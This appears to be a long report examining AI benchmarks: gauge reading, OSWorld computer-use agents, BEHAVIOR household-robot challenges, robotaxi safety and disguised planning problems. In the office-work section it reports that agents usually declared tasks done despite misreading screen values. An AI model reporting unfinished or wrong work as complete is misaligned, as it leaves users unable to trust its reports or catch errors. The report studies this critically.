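Models also struggle to read pointers on other instruments. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín et al., 2026) tested models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families on videos of moving circular, linear and Vernier gauges (the last have a second, sliding scale for fine readings). The models had only a limited ability to follow the needle and interpret the scale, and the researchers judged them too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring. A factory robot that had to read old dials would face the same problem.

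There is also a large gap on Humanity's Sixth Sense, another test of visual reasoning, where AI scored 53.6% and people 93.1%.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models with 161 questions about scientific images, such as protein gels, and provides tools to enlarge and measure them. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in all three attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with 64%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 63%. The three-attempt rule makes VIALS-AA stricter than ClockBench, so 64% on VIALS-AA may reflect better performance than 66.7% on ClockBench. Artificial Analysis gives no human score, so it is unclear whether the models are behind people at all.

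One of its examples resembles a clock error. The task was to find protein spot 22 on a gel and estimate its weight from the scale at the side. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and gave the right range. xAI's Grok 4.7 looked at the picture 20 times and drew guide lines but still gave the wrong range, apparently because it measured the position of the printed "22" and its arrow instead of the faint spot they pointed to.

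AI has caught up with people on one spatial test, Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*. An agent looks at about 20 photos of an apartment and draws its floor plan, for 50 apartments in a row. Random plans would score 0, and perfect plans score 1. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people. GPT-5.4, which led the Index's clock chart, scored 0.271.

The tie is less precise than it looks because people drew plans for only 12 of the 50 apartments. The agents could also keep notes from one apartment to the next. Still, the agents have improved since the test came out in May 2026, when the best score was about 0.36.

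Blueprint-Bench tests a different spatial skill, though. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect to which, and most of the rest on the number of rooms and doors. Rotating or mirroring a plan doesn't change its score. A model can do well by noticing that the same doorway appears in two photos, without judging any angle accurately. On a clock, by contrast, misjudging the minute hand by 30° changes the answer by five minutes, and mirroring the dial turns 2:35 into 9:25.

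## Agents that use a computer

An agent that operates a computer has to read the screen accurately, as a model does with a clock, but it also has to choose a series of actions and notice when one goes wrong. The AI Index's main evidence on this ability is OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within about 6 percentage points of human performance. By August 2026, the best score was 90.2%. But most OSWorld tasks take a person only a few minutes, and agents still fail more than half of a newer set of tasks that typically take more than an hour.

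### One task from start to finish

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its benchmark with a bookkeeping task. The user asks the agent to update a spreadsheet of expenses with the recent transactions in a folder. The transactions are pictures of receipts, so the agent has to read each picture and put the right entries into the right cells.

The agent works on a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer that researchers can reset after each attempt. A setup file downloads the spreadsheet and the receipts to the machine and opens the spreadsheet. Tasks often start partway through like this because people tend to want help when they have already started something.

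At each step, the agent receives a screenshot, a text description of the screen called an accessibility tree, or both. The tree lists the buttons, menus and text fields with their names and positions. The agent responds with a line of code for a mouse or keyboard action, such as clicking at the point (300, 540), typing text or pressing Ctrl+C, or it can wait. The cycle repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.

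A script then grades the result. For the bookkeeping task, it retrieves the finished spreadsheet and compares certain cells with those in a correct copy. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, it checks that none remain. The scripts check only the final state of the machine, so an agent that opens the wrong menu and then recovers gets full credit. Some can award partial credit, so an OSWorld score is not strictly the share of tasks an agent completes in full.

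Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, some because they require a feature that the program no longer has. An agent gets credit for declaring them impossible. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 8.1%, more than any model in the original experiments scored from screenshots alone.

### The students behind the human baseline

The human baseline is 72.36%, or 267 of the 369 tasks, though the Index gives it as 72.35%. Xie and colleagues measured it with computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. Their median time was 112 seconds per task.

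The OSWorld paper does not analyze why the students failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Epoch AI, which has reviewed the benchmark in detail, assumes a mix of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks. The human baseline therefore shows what a newcomer to these programs can do on a somewhat flawed test. Someone who edits spreadsheets every day would probably score higher on the spreadsheet tasks.

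### From 12% to 66.3%

The two scores almost certainly come from different versions of the test. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that created the benchmark, released a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent roughly two months fixing some 300 problems that users had reported. Some websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, and some grading scripts rejected valid solutions. For example, one task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, but the script accepted only one way of treating the empty line between them.

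XLANG Lab wrote that it mainly changed the grading scripts and altered instructions only when necessary, to keep scores comparable. Epoch AI found that the update changed most of the instructions, and that about another 10% had changed since. Either way, the repairs probably explain some of the rise, because agents can now pass tasks that were previously broken. The human baseline is still the students' score on the unrepaired tasks, and they would probably have done better on the repaired ones too.

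Later agents were also allowed more steps. GPT-4 got the first score, 12.24%, by reading the accessibility tree, with a limit of 15 steps. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The scaffold matters at least as much. With 100 steps, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% by itself and 56.0% inside a scaffold called Agent S2.5.

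Better models still explain a large part of the rise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with only 15 steps and without the accessibility tree, scored three and a half times as high as GPT-4 had. XLANG Lab attributed the success of the leading models in mid-2025 mainly to training on large amounts of recorded human computer use.

### Higher scores before and after the Index

The 66.3% is the score of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. It was not the year's highest score, and several systems had passed it by the time the Index came out in April 2026.

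| Date | System | Score | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 (original test) | GPT-4 | 12.2% | 15 |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | 150 |
| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, best of ten attempts | 69.9% | 100 |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, best of ten attempts | 72.6% | 100 |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 100 |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 100 |
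| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 100 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 |

The Index team takes each year's best score, so its 2025 figure should have been 72.6%, just above the students' score. The system that scored 72.6% tried each task ten times and submitted the best attempt, which is more than most users would pay for. But HIPPO Agent scored 74.5% without multiple attempts in February 2026, so the Index's statement that agents were still below the human baseline on OSWorld was out of date when it appeared.

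Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld without an accessibility tree or a separate way to run code, whereas Intelligence-Indeed Agent could also write code. Epoch AI judges that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, so a score of about 90% may be close to the highest OSWorld can measure. Such a score would not prove that an agent can do every valid task, because some of the faulty tasks are too easy to pass.

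### How real the "real computer tasks" are

Stanford HAI describes OSWorld as a test of "real computer tasks across operating systems". It uses real programs, and many of its tasks come from forums, tutorials and how-to sites. But all 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. A separate set contains 43 of these tasks adapted for Windows.

OSWorld tests models on Linux and free office programs, while most office workers use Windows and Microsoft Office. Epoch AI doubts that this difference matters much. If companies train their models mainly on the more popular programs, OSWorld may even understate how well the models use those programs.

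A bigger limitation is that the tasks are small. According to an analysis that Epoch AI cites, the median task can be done in six actions, such as clicks and text entries. In one task of that length, the agent has to fill the background of an image with green and leave the foreground object alone. Only about 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions. People do these tasks on real computers, but usually as a small part of a larger job.

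OSWorld also tests mouse use less than its name suggests. Epoch AI found that an agent can do about 15% of the tasks entirely in a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and short Python programs. For example, one task is to fill each blank cell in a table with the value above it, which takes a few lines of Python. That is fine for a user who only wants the table fixed, but it makes the score a weaker measure of how well the agent would handle a program that it can operate only by clicking.

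*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals across over 300 tasks, with AI models as judges. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Partial credit usually raises a score, so the lower figure may mean that the agent often reached the right result while skipping some of the expected goals. The judges may also have been stricter than OSWorld's scoring scripts.

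Some of the faulty tasks that Epoch AI found can reject correct work, and others can accept bad work. In one, the agent must find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the task's script requires a noon pickup time that the instruction never mentions. In another, the agent must zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, but the script accepts a zoom level of 10%, which makes the cells unreadable. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, so their difficulty can change from month to month.

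Many other instructions are merely vague. One asks the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the words inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether anyone could fairly be expected to know which was meant. An agent can use the software well and still fail because it interpreted the instruction differently from the person who wrote the grading script.

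*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five agent benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the grader had rejected a valid solution. If the same rate applied to Claude Opus 4.5 on OSWorld, its score would rise from 66.3% to between 71% and 72%. This correction is rough because Qian did not check runs that graders had passed, and some of those were probably failures.

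### How small errors add up

Errors add up over the steps of a computer task just as they do in research tasks. If an agent gets each of *n* independent steps right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*.

| Reliability per step | 6 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| 98% | 89% | 67% | 55% | 0.2% |
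| 99.5% | 97% | 90% | 86% | 22% |

If an agent's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 98%, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 12% to 67%. That is almost exactly the rise the Index reports for OSWorld, so a modest improvement in how often an agent takes the right action could produce a large improvement in the score. Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time at each step would complete nearly all six-step tasks but fail most 300-step tasks.

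The formula is only an illustration, because agents can correct some errors and the errors are not independent. An agent that misunderstands the instruction may carry out every later step correctly and still produce the wrong result.

### Tasks that take more than an hour

*OSWorld 2.0*, released by XLANG Lab and collaborators in June 2026, tests agents on 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Agents take more than 300 steps per task on average, compared with about 30 in the original.

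In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim on an outdated company website. It has to follow a tutorial, work out the correct amount from messy receipts, trace the order through an email inbox and a bank account, and find employee details in an old report. Partway through, a new email changes what the agent should do. The agent can resolve one inconsistency in the records only by asking a simulated user.

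A script checks each task at about 27 points on average. Epoch AI reports the share of tasks in which an agent passes every check, and the benchmark's leaderboard also gives the average share of checks passed. The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

The formula predicts a drop of about this size. If Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of tasks that take 30 steps, it should complete 83.5% to the tenth power, or about 16%, of tasks that take 300. The close match is partly luck, since the longer tasks are also different kinds of tasks. XLANG Lab and collaborators found that agents forgot constraints the user had stated, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check the result. The agents rarely failed at basic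 clicking or coding. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

Success also fell toward zero on the longest tasks, even where partial scores stayed high. But length does not fully explain which tasks were hard for agents. Even within this one benchmark, they struggled with some tasks that people found easy.

Later scores are much higher. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a page with the benchmark's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 completes 44.33% of the tasks in full and earns 77.67% with partial credit. (44.33% matches 43 tasks out of 97 but no whole number out of 108, so the result may leave out some tasks. If the agent had failed all the missing ones, its score would be about 40%.)

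Claude Opus 5's errors are far from independent. If it had a 77.67% chance of passing each check, regardless of how it did on the others, it would pass all 27 only about 0.1% of the time. It actually did so on more than two fifths of the tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks.

### One success and dependable success

All these scores measure how many tasks an agent completes, usually in one attempt at each. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds also needs to know whether it will get the same request right every time.

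τ-bench, another benchmark in the Index, tests this kind of work. The agent acts as a customer service representative, for example for a shop or an airline. It chats with a user, looks up records, follows the company's policies and makes changes in a database, and the grader typically checks whether the database ends up in the right state. In early 2026, seven leading models scored between 62.9% and 70.2% per attempt, with Claude Opus 4.5 in first place.

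Only repeated runs can show how dependable an agent is, because a single-attempt score of 70.2%, such as Claude Opus 4.5's, is compatible with succeeding eight times in a row on anywhere from 6% to 70% of requests. If every attempt had an independent 70.2% chance of success, the agent would succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time. But some requests are easier than others, and any such variation raises the figure. It would reach 70.2% if the agent always succeeded on that share of requests and always failed on the rest.

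The 2024 paper "τ-bench" tested agents on the same tasks repeatedly. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its attempts at the shop tasks, and completed about a quarter of the tasks in all eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, that share would have been about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore much more consistent than it would have been under that assumption, but still far less dependable than its 61% score might suggest.

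Repeated runs of OSWorld-Verified also suggest that Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved many tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. According to Yutori, it averaged 62.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard deviation would have been about 2.5 points if the agent had had an independent 62.6% chance of solving each task. Two of its runs would disagree on roughly 16% of the tasks, compared with 47% if its chances were the same on every task.

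This also limits how much an agent can gain by trying again. Letting the same agent make ten attempts and choose the best one to submit raised its score only from 62.6% to 69.9%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 62.6% chance of success, at least one of the ten would almost always have succeeded. The agent must therefore have failed some tasks on all ten attempts, or often submitted a failed attempt when another had succeeded.

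An agent that fails the same tasks every time is easier to work with than one that fails at random, because users can learn which tasks to do themselves. A single success rate does not distinguish between the two.

### Websites, research questions and office programs

WebArena gives agents 812 tasks, such as finding information or changing a setting, on copies of websites. The grader checks the resulting state of the site. The Index reports that the best score rose from about 15% in 2023 to 74.3% in early 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. It describes this gap between agents and people as the smallest remaining among its agent benchmarks.

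The size of that gap depends heavily on who takes the test. When Xie and colleagues gave their students 100 WebArena tasks, the students got 88% right, which would make the gap about 14 points instead of 4. A sample of 100 is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 10-point difference. The WebArena tasks also come from only 241 templates, so many are variations on one another, and the agents' score is less precise than it would be with 812 independent tasks.

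The gap between agents and people was wider on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web, opening files and combining information from several sources. The best score rose from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% in September 2025, while people scored 92%. The September score is the oldest agent result in the Index, so it is a poor guide to late 2026.

Live websites seem to be harder for agents than copies of websites. On ClawBench, which tests agents on live sites, the score was only about 33% in September 2026. Some of the difficulty may come from the sites themselves. When XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld, it found shopping sites that blocked the agent as a bot, CAPTCHAs, and pages that had changed since the tasks were written. A person could easily get past most of these obstacles. For a user who wants an agent to book a trip, an agent that gets blocked is about as unhelpful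 as one that misunderstands the page.

In more controlled settings, short computer tasks are nearly solved. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. With code tools instead of the browser, the top models scored slightly higher at a third to half of the cost. Weaker models tended to fail the same tasks on repeated attempts.

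Most of the remaining errors came from agents misreading values on the screen, and the agents usually reported the work as done anyway. A 2% error rate is low, but a user who receives a finished spreadsheet and a confident report has no easy way to find the wrong number.

Even the strongest models fall short on less tidy work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, met the organization's standard for an employee.

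## Robots and household tasks

Like a computer agent, a household robot has to complete a long series of actions without a mistake that ruins the task, but it also has to move between rooms and handle objects. The AI Index's 12% for "real household tasks" is the winning score from a 2025 competition run in simulation. The 2026 winner scored 48.2% on a larger set of tasks.

### Where the 12% comes from

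The competition was the first BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which 18 teams submitted programs to control a simulated robot. According to the challenge's announcement (2025), the robot was Galaxea's R1 Pro, "a wheeled humanoid", and there were 50 tasks. These included washing dog toys, spraying for bugs and making a pizza.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) lists the winning team, Robot Learning Collective, with a full success rate of 12.4% on the held-out test, which used starting positions that the organizers hid from the teams. Each task had ten hidden setups, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a report from the 2026 runner-up, so 12.4% is 62 successes in 500 attempts. The second team had 57 successes, so chance could easily have reversed their order.

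The Index's figure is the top score, as it was for the clock test. On the public setups, which all 18 teams attempted, the median success rate was about 1%, and five teams never completed a task.

The press turned this into a claim about physical robots. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026) reported that humanoid robots "still fail roughly 88% of household tasks". The R1 Pro has a head and two arms, but no physical robot took part. Stanford HAI knew this, since its article *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* (2025) included directions for downloading the simulation. The main text of the Index's technical chapter also describes BEHAVIOR-1K as a simulation benchmark, but the mistake is in the highlight, which is the part most people read.

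### What an attempt involves

BEHAVIOR-1K consists of 1,000 household activities drawn from surveys, and the 2025 challenge used 50 of them. Each activity has formal goal conditions. In a gift-basket task, for example, every candle must end up inside a basket. The simulator models cloth, liquids, heat and cutting, so a robot can wipe up a spill or cook a meal.

The robot's control program receives pictures from a camera on the head and one on each wrist, depth measurements, and the positions of the robot's joints. It sends back commands of 23 numbers each, which move the wheels, torso, arms and grippers. Human operators, who controlled the same simulated robot with handheld controllers and a pair of toy arms, took an average of 6.6 minutes per task. At 30 commands per second, a task of that length takes about 12,000 commands. For each task, the program had up to twice the operators' average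 time.

The hidden test was easier than a real home in that it used the same tasks and three simulated homes as training. The organizers changed only the starting positions of the robot and the relevant objects, and teams had 200 demonstrations of every task. A robot sold for home use would have to work in rooms it had never seen.

The challenge has no human baseline. The demonstrations show that a person can do every task with this robot's body, but not how often a person would fail, because the organizers' quality rules excluded failed grasps and accidental collisions.

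### The Q-score

The challenge ranks teams by Q-score, which gives partial credit. For each attempt:

Q = goal conditions met ÷ all goal conditions

The organizers average this over the attempts at each task and then over the tasks. If a goal can be met in several ways, they count the closest match. Robot Learning Collective's Q-score was 26.0%, more than twice its full success rate.

Suppose every task had four conditions, such as placing each of four candles in a basket. A robot that placed only one candle before time ran out would get a Q-score of 25% for that attempt without completing the task. The following results would produce both of the team's scores.

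| Result of the attempt | Attempts | Q per attempt | Total Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions met | 62 | 1 | 62 |
| One condition met | 272 | 0.25 | 68 |
| No conditions met | 166 | 0 | 0 |
| All attempts | 500 | | 130 |

Dividing 130 by 500 gives 26%, and dividing 62 by 500 gives 12.4%. The real tasks have different numbers of conditions, so the true breakdown was different. But however the partial credit was spread, the 438 failed attempts must have averaged a Q of about 0.16, so most of them were not close to succeeding.

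Stanford HAI describes the 26% as the share of objectives completed "at an acceptable quality", but the score measures only the goal conditions. A robot that knocks over a lamp on its way to the basket can still get full marks, unless the lamp is part of the goal.

### Why RLBench scores are so much higher

The Index contrasts the 12% with 89.4% on RLBench, another robot benchmark, and attributes the gap to the difference between "predictable lab settings and unpredictable household environments". Both benchmarks are simulations, so the contrast doesn't show how robots perform in the real world.

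The RLBench score covers 18 short tasks, such as stacking items or operating a simple mechanism, with 100 demonstrations of each. The best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% with a method called EquAct. Teams in the BEHAVIOR Challenge scored lower even though they had twice as many demonstrations per task.

The length of the tasks could explain most of the gap, because errors compound over a robot's actions as they do over an agent's clicks. A robot that succeeded at each action 89.4% of the time would complete 19 in a row only about 12% of the time, and BEHAVIOR tasks often involve dozens of actions. The tasks also require navigation between rooms, two-handed work and a wider range of skills. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026), the winning team's account of its return to the competition, reports that many attempts ended after a single failed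 grasp.

### Vision-language-action models

The top two programs of 2025 were both vision-language-action models. These are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, replacing the separate programs that older robots used for seeing, planning and acting. Both teams started from π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence.

π0.5 has two parts. The larger one is a vision-language model, already trained on pictures and text, which processes the camera images and the task. The smaller one starts with random numbers and refines them in several passes into a short sequence of movements. In the winning team's 2026 version, the sequence has 30 steps, or about one second of motion. The robot carries out part of a sequence, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

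A model that sees only the current images may not be able to tell which stage of a task it has reached. For example, a robot facing a closed fridge may be about to fetch the food or may have just put it away. Robot Learning Collective therefore trained its model to estimate the stage. The team also replaced written instructions with a learned code for each task, so the program behind the 12% figure could not follow a request for anything outside its 50 tasks, however simple.

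Stanford HAI calls data the biggest constraint on such models. Language models learn from billions of pages of existing text, but someone has to produce each robot example with either a physical robot or a detailed simulation. The 2025 challenge supplied 10,000 demonstrations totaling more than 1,200 hours. Some developers now generate artificial training data with models that imitate physics, such as Nvidia's Cosmos.

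The kind of data matters too, because the demonstrations contain almost no mistakes and therefore few examples of how to recover from one. Larchenko and colleagues generated examples of recovery for one task, turning on a radio, and the success rate on that task rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. They did not repeat this for all 100 tasks in the 2026 challenge because writing recoveries for each new task took too long.

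Better use of existing data also helps. On the 50 original tasks, the team's Q-score rose from 26.0% to 37.1% in a year, although the demonstrations of those tasks had not changed. Larchenko and colleagues credit longer training, demonstrations of the 50 new tasks, improvements to the model and bug fixes. They had concluded in 2025 that their model was undertrained, so the same data could have supported a better result than its 12.4%.

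### The 2026 challenge

The second BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) had twice as many tasks, more homes and a stricter time limit. The best scores still rose sharply.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Simulated homes | 3 | 7 |
| Demonstrations per task | 200 | 200 |
| Time limit, compared with human operators' average | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Hidden setups per task | 10 | 20 |
| Winner's full success rate | 12.4% | 48.2% |
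| Winner's Q-score | 26.0% | 68.3% |

The North Star won in 2026. A Huawei team with the same name came fourth in 2025, with 7.6%. The winner's failed attempts also came closer to success than those of the previous winner. Its two scores imply that these attempts earned an average Q of about 0.39, up from 0.16.

Easier tasks explain little of the rise. The runner-up, whose official success rate was 41.2%, also tested its system on the public setups, where it completed 38.1% of attempts at the 50 original tasks and 43.8% at the new ones. The new tasks were a little easier for this system, but its success rate on the original tasks was still about three times the 2025 winner's, even though it had less time.

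Scores that teams measure themselves warrant more caution. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system called A²-MEAS scored 45.4% on the public setups, but the entry under that name scored 32.0% in the official hidden test. The two results may come from different versions, or the developers may have tuned the system too closely to the public setups. By contrast, the runner-up's own estimate of 40.9% almost matched its official score.

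He and colleagues built the runner-up on Cosmos 3, which predicts upcoming video frames along with the robot's movements. Their basic program completed 21.3% of attempts at the 100 tasks. Adding a small specialized module for each of 17 groups of tasks raised this to 26.9%. The rate reached 38.1% after they chose the best configuration for each task and added modules for picking up, placing, opening and closing. Much of the improvement therefore came from specialization, which may not help with tasks that no module was trained for.

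This system was capable of completing many of the tasks it failed. When He and colleagues took the best result for each setup from all their past evaluations, the success rate was 79.5%. So in roughly two thirds of the cases where a typical run failed, another run or configuration had succeeded. The competition reasonably bans this kind of selection, since a failed attempt in a real home cannot be undone. But the result suggests that more consistent execution could raise scores considerably without new skills.

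### General models in control of robots

In 2026, teams also began to put general AI models in charge of robots. Larchenko and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks on which their own model did badly. GPT-6 Astra first practiced each task on training setups, where it could save and restore the scene, compare its movements with human demonstrations and write notes. In the test, it examined the camera images, measured distances and set goals such as a position for the gripper. A conventional controller worked out the joint movements.

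GPT-6 Astra's average Q-score on those tasks was 63.9%, compared with 10.8% for the specialized model. The comparison was biased toward GPT-6 Astra because the team had chosen tasks where its own model was weak and where, in many cases, GPT-6 Astra had already done better in trials. GPT-6 Astra was also far too slow for a real kitchen. The simulation paused while the model processed each step, so a typical attempt ran about 17 times slower than real time. Each attempt typically cost tens of dollars.

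In a broader test, SenseNova's system prepared GPT-6 Astra with knowledge drawn from the demonstrations. According to He et al., it succeeded in 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparation and testing took more than 400 minutes per task on average.

Human operators had demonstrated all of these chores, but GPT-6 Astra completed little more than a third of them, even with preparation and special software. The same model solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest level, which is evidence that a single model's abilities can be uneven.

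General models are catching up with specialized ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* cites a test of 42 robot tasks in which GPT-6 Astra outranked the 40 public robot-control models it was compared with, although it had trouble with precision and fast movement. Success also varies by type of task. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), 38% of the three strongest agents' attempts to transport objects succeeded, compared with only 11% of their attempts to use tools.

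Good judgment in text may not carry over to a robot either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A model can therefore pass a written safety test and still be dangerous when it has to recognize the objects and people around it. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't estimate how often such failures would happen in a home.

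### Physical robots

The Index does not report a success rate for any physical robot working in people's homes. Its most detailed example of humanoid work comes from a factory, where the work was much more uniform than housework. Figure AI's Figure 02 spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about one every 50 seconds. The Index does not report how many parts the robot dropped or how often a person had to step in, so the figures show that it could do repetitive work for months, but not how reliably.

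Physical Intelligence's models have folded laundry on different types of robot without retraining for each task. The Index gives no success rate for this, but an independent comparison in the A²-MEAS paper gives some idea of how π0.5, an earlier model from the company, performs. The comparison used physical robots on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 trials per task. π0.5 succeeded in 26.7% of the 240 trials. The paper's own model, without the parts of A²-MEAS that plan corrections, succeeded in 57.9%.

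Those developers had an interest in the result, and success on tabletop tasks does not show that a robot can clean a house. Still, these success rates are for real objects, while the Index's 12% comes from simulation. We cannot use them to tell whether physical robots do better or worse than simulated ones, because the tasks are different from BEHAVIOR's and much shorter.

The same researchers tested recovery from mistakes while a robot made pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes. After a failure at either of two steps involving the filter, their model rarely recovered by repeating the same action, succeeding on a retry in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. With an added component that used the history of the failed attempt, it succeeded in 94 and 82 trials, respectively.

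General models can also direct physical humanoids. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that tidied a kitchen it had not seen before. GPT Astra chose where the robot went and what it did, using a memory of the room and a library of ready-made skills such as picking up objects and opening drawers. The robot gathered coffee bags and threw away spoiled milk and juice. The demonstration shows that such a system can work in an unfamiliar room, which the BEHAVIOR Challenge does not test, but it does not show how often the system succeeds.

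Companies are already promoting household robots. The Norwegian company 1X opened a waiting list for a $20,000 model, with US deliveries planned for 2026. Stanford HAI notes that most companies' milestones are still plans, and that the companies describe intended uses instead of verified results. Past forecasts are a reason for caution. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

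### Robotaxis

Self-driving taxis are the clearest case of AI working in the physical world at scale. According to Stanford HAI, Waymo had about 2,500 cars in late 2025 and provided around 450,000 trips a week in five US cities, or roughly 26 trips per car per day. Its paid trips in California alone came to about 284,000 a week, according to filings with the state's Public Utilities Commission. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided an estimated 11 million driverless rides in 2025, up from 4 million the year before.

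These services run mostly in areas with good weather, and remote staff can take over when a car needs help. The Index does not report how often this happens. Driving in city traffic is hard, but a taxi does not have to handle objects, and its task varies much less between trips than a household robot's does between chores.

The safety evidence is encouraging, though it comes from Waymo itself. The company compared crashes involving its driverless cars through September 2025 with an estimate for human drivers driving the same distance in the same areas. The categories in the Index's chart add up to 94 crashes with a reported injury for Waymo and an estimated 501 for human drivers, or about 81% fewer for Waymo.

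Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 8 crashes between vehicles, compared with 198 for human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 44 and 76. The chart does not show who was at fault, so in some of those 44 crashes, another driver may have run into a Waymo.

Waymo's comparison is more informative about safety than federal crash reports because it adjusts for distance driven, though the company has an interest in the outcome. The federal reports only count incidents. Companies reported 10 to 25 incidents a month involving automated driving systems in the early years after reporting began in 2021, and often more than 80 a month in late 2024 and 2025, but the number of driverless cars on the road also grew.

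## Why ability is uneven

Most explanations of why AI can prove theorems but struggles with housework concern how developers train it. A few focus instead on human skill, much of which nobody writes down. The explanations overlap, and a result that seems to support one often fits another equally well.

### What the training data contain

A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a large amount of text, so it gets the most practice at whatever people write about most. The web is full of worked physics problems, but few people describe how hard to grip a wet glass, and a description would not give a robot the forces and joint positions it needs. If data explain the unevenness, models should do well in subjects with a large literature, badly at physical skills, and worse on unusual versions of familiar things.

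The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. The web has plenty of clock pictures, but most show about 10:10, so they do little to help a model learn to read other times, such as 2:35.

A shortage of data can't be the whole problem for robots. The team that won the 2025 household competition did better on the same tasks a year later without new demonstrations of them.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a contest in solving abstract puzzles, concluded that the best models' reasoning was still limited by what their training had covered. If so, a model should do worse when a problem is made to look unfamiliar, even if its logic stays the same.

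### Planning problems in disguise

Researchers have tested this by disguising planning problems, a method associated with the 2023 benchmark PlanBench. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), the planning study that the AI Index charts, used this method on eight types of problem. Its problems differ from PlanBench's, and most are considerably harder.

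One type of problem is Blocksworld, a block-stacking task. Each description lists the objects, the allowed actions, the starting position and the goal. In the disguised version, random strings replace all the names. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and software checked every step of its plan. The table includes LAMA, a conventional planning program, for comparison.

| | Blocksworld, normal (of 45) | Blocksworld, disguised (of 45) | All types, normal (of 360) | All types, disguised (of 360) |
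|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 28 | 155 | 146 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19 | 3 | 157 | 93 |
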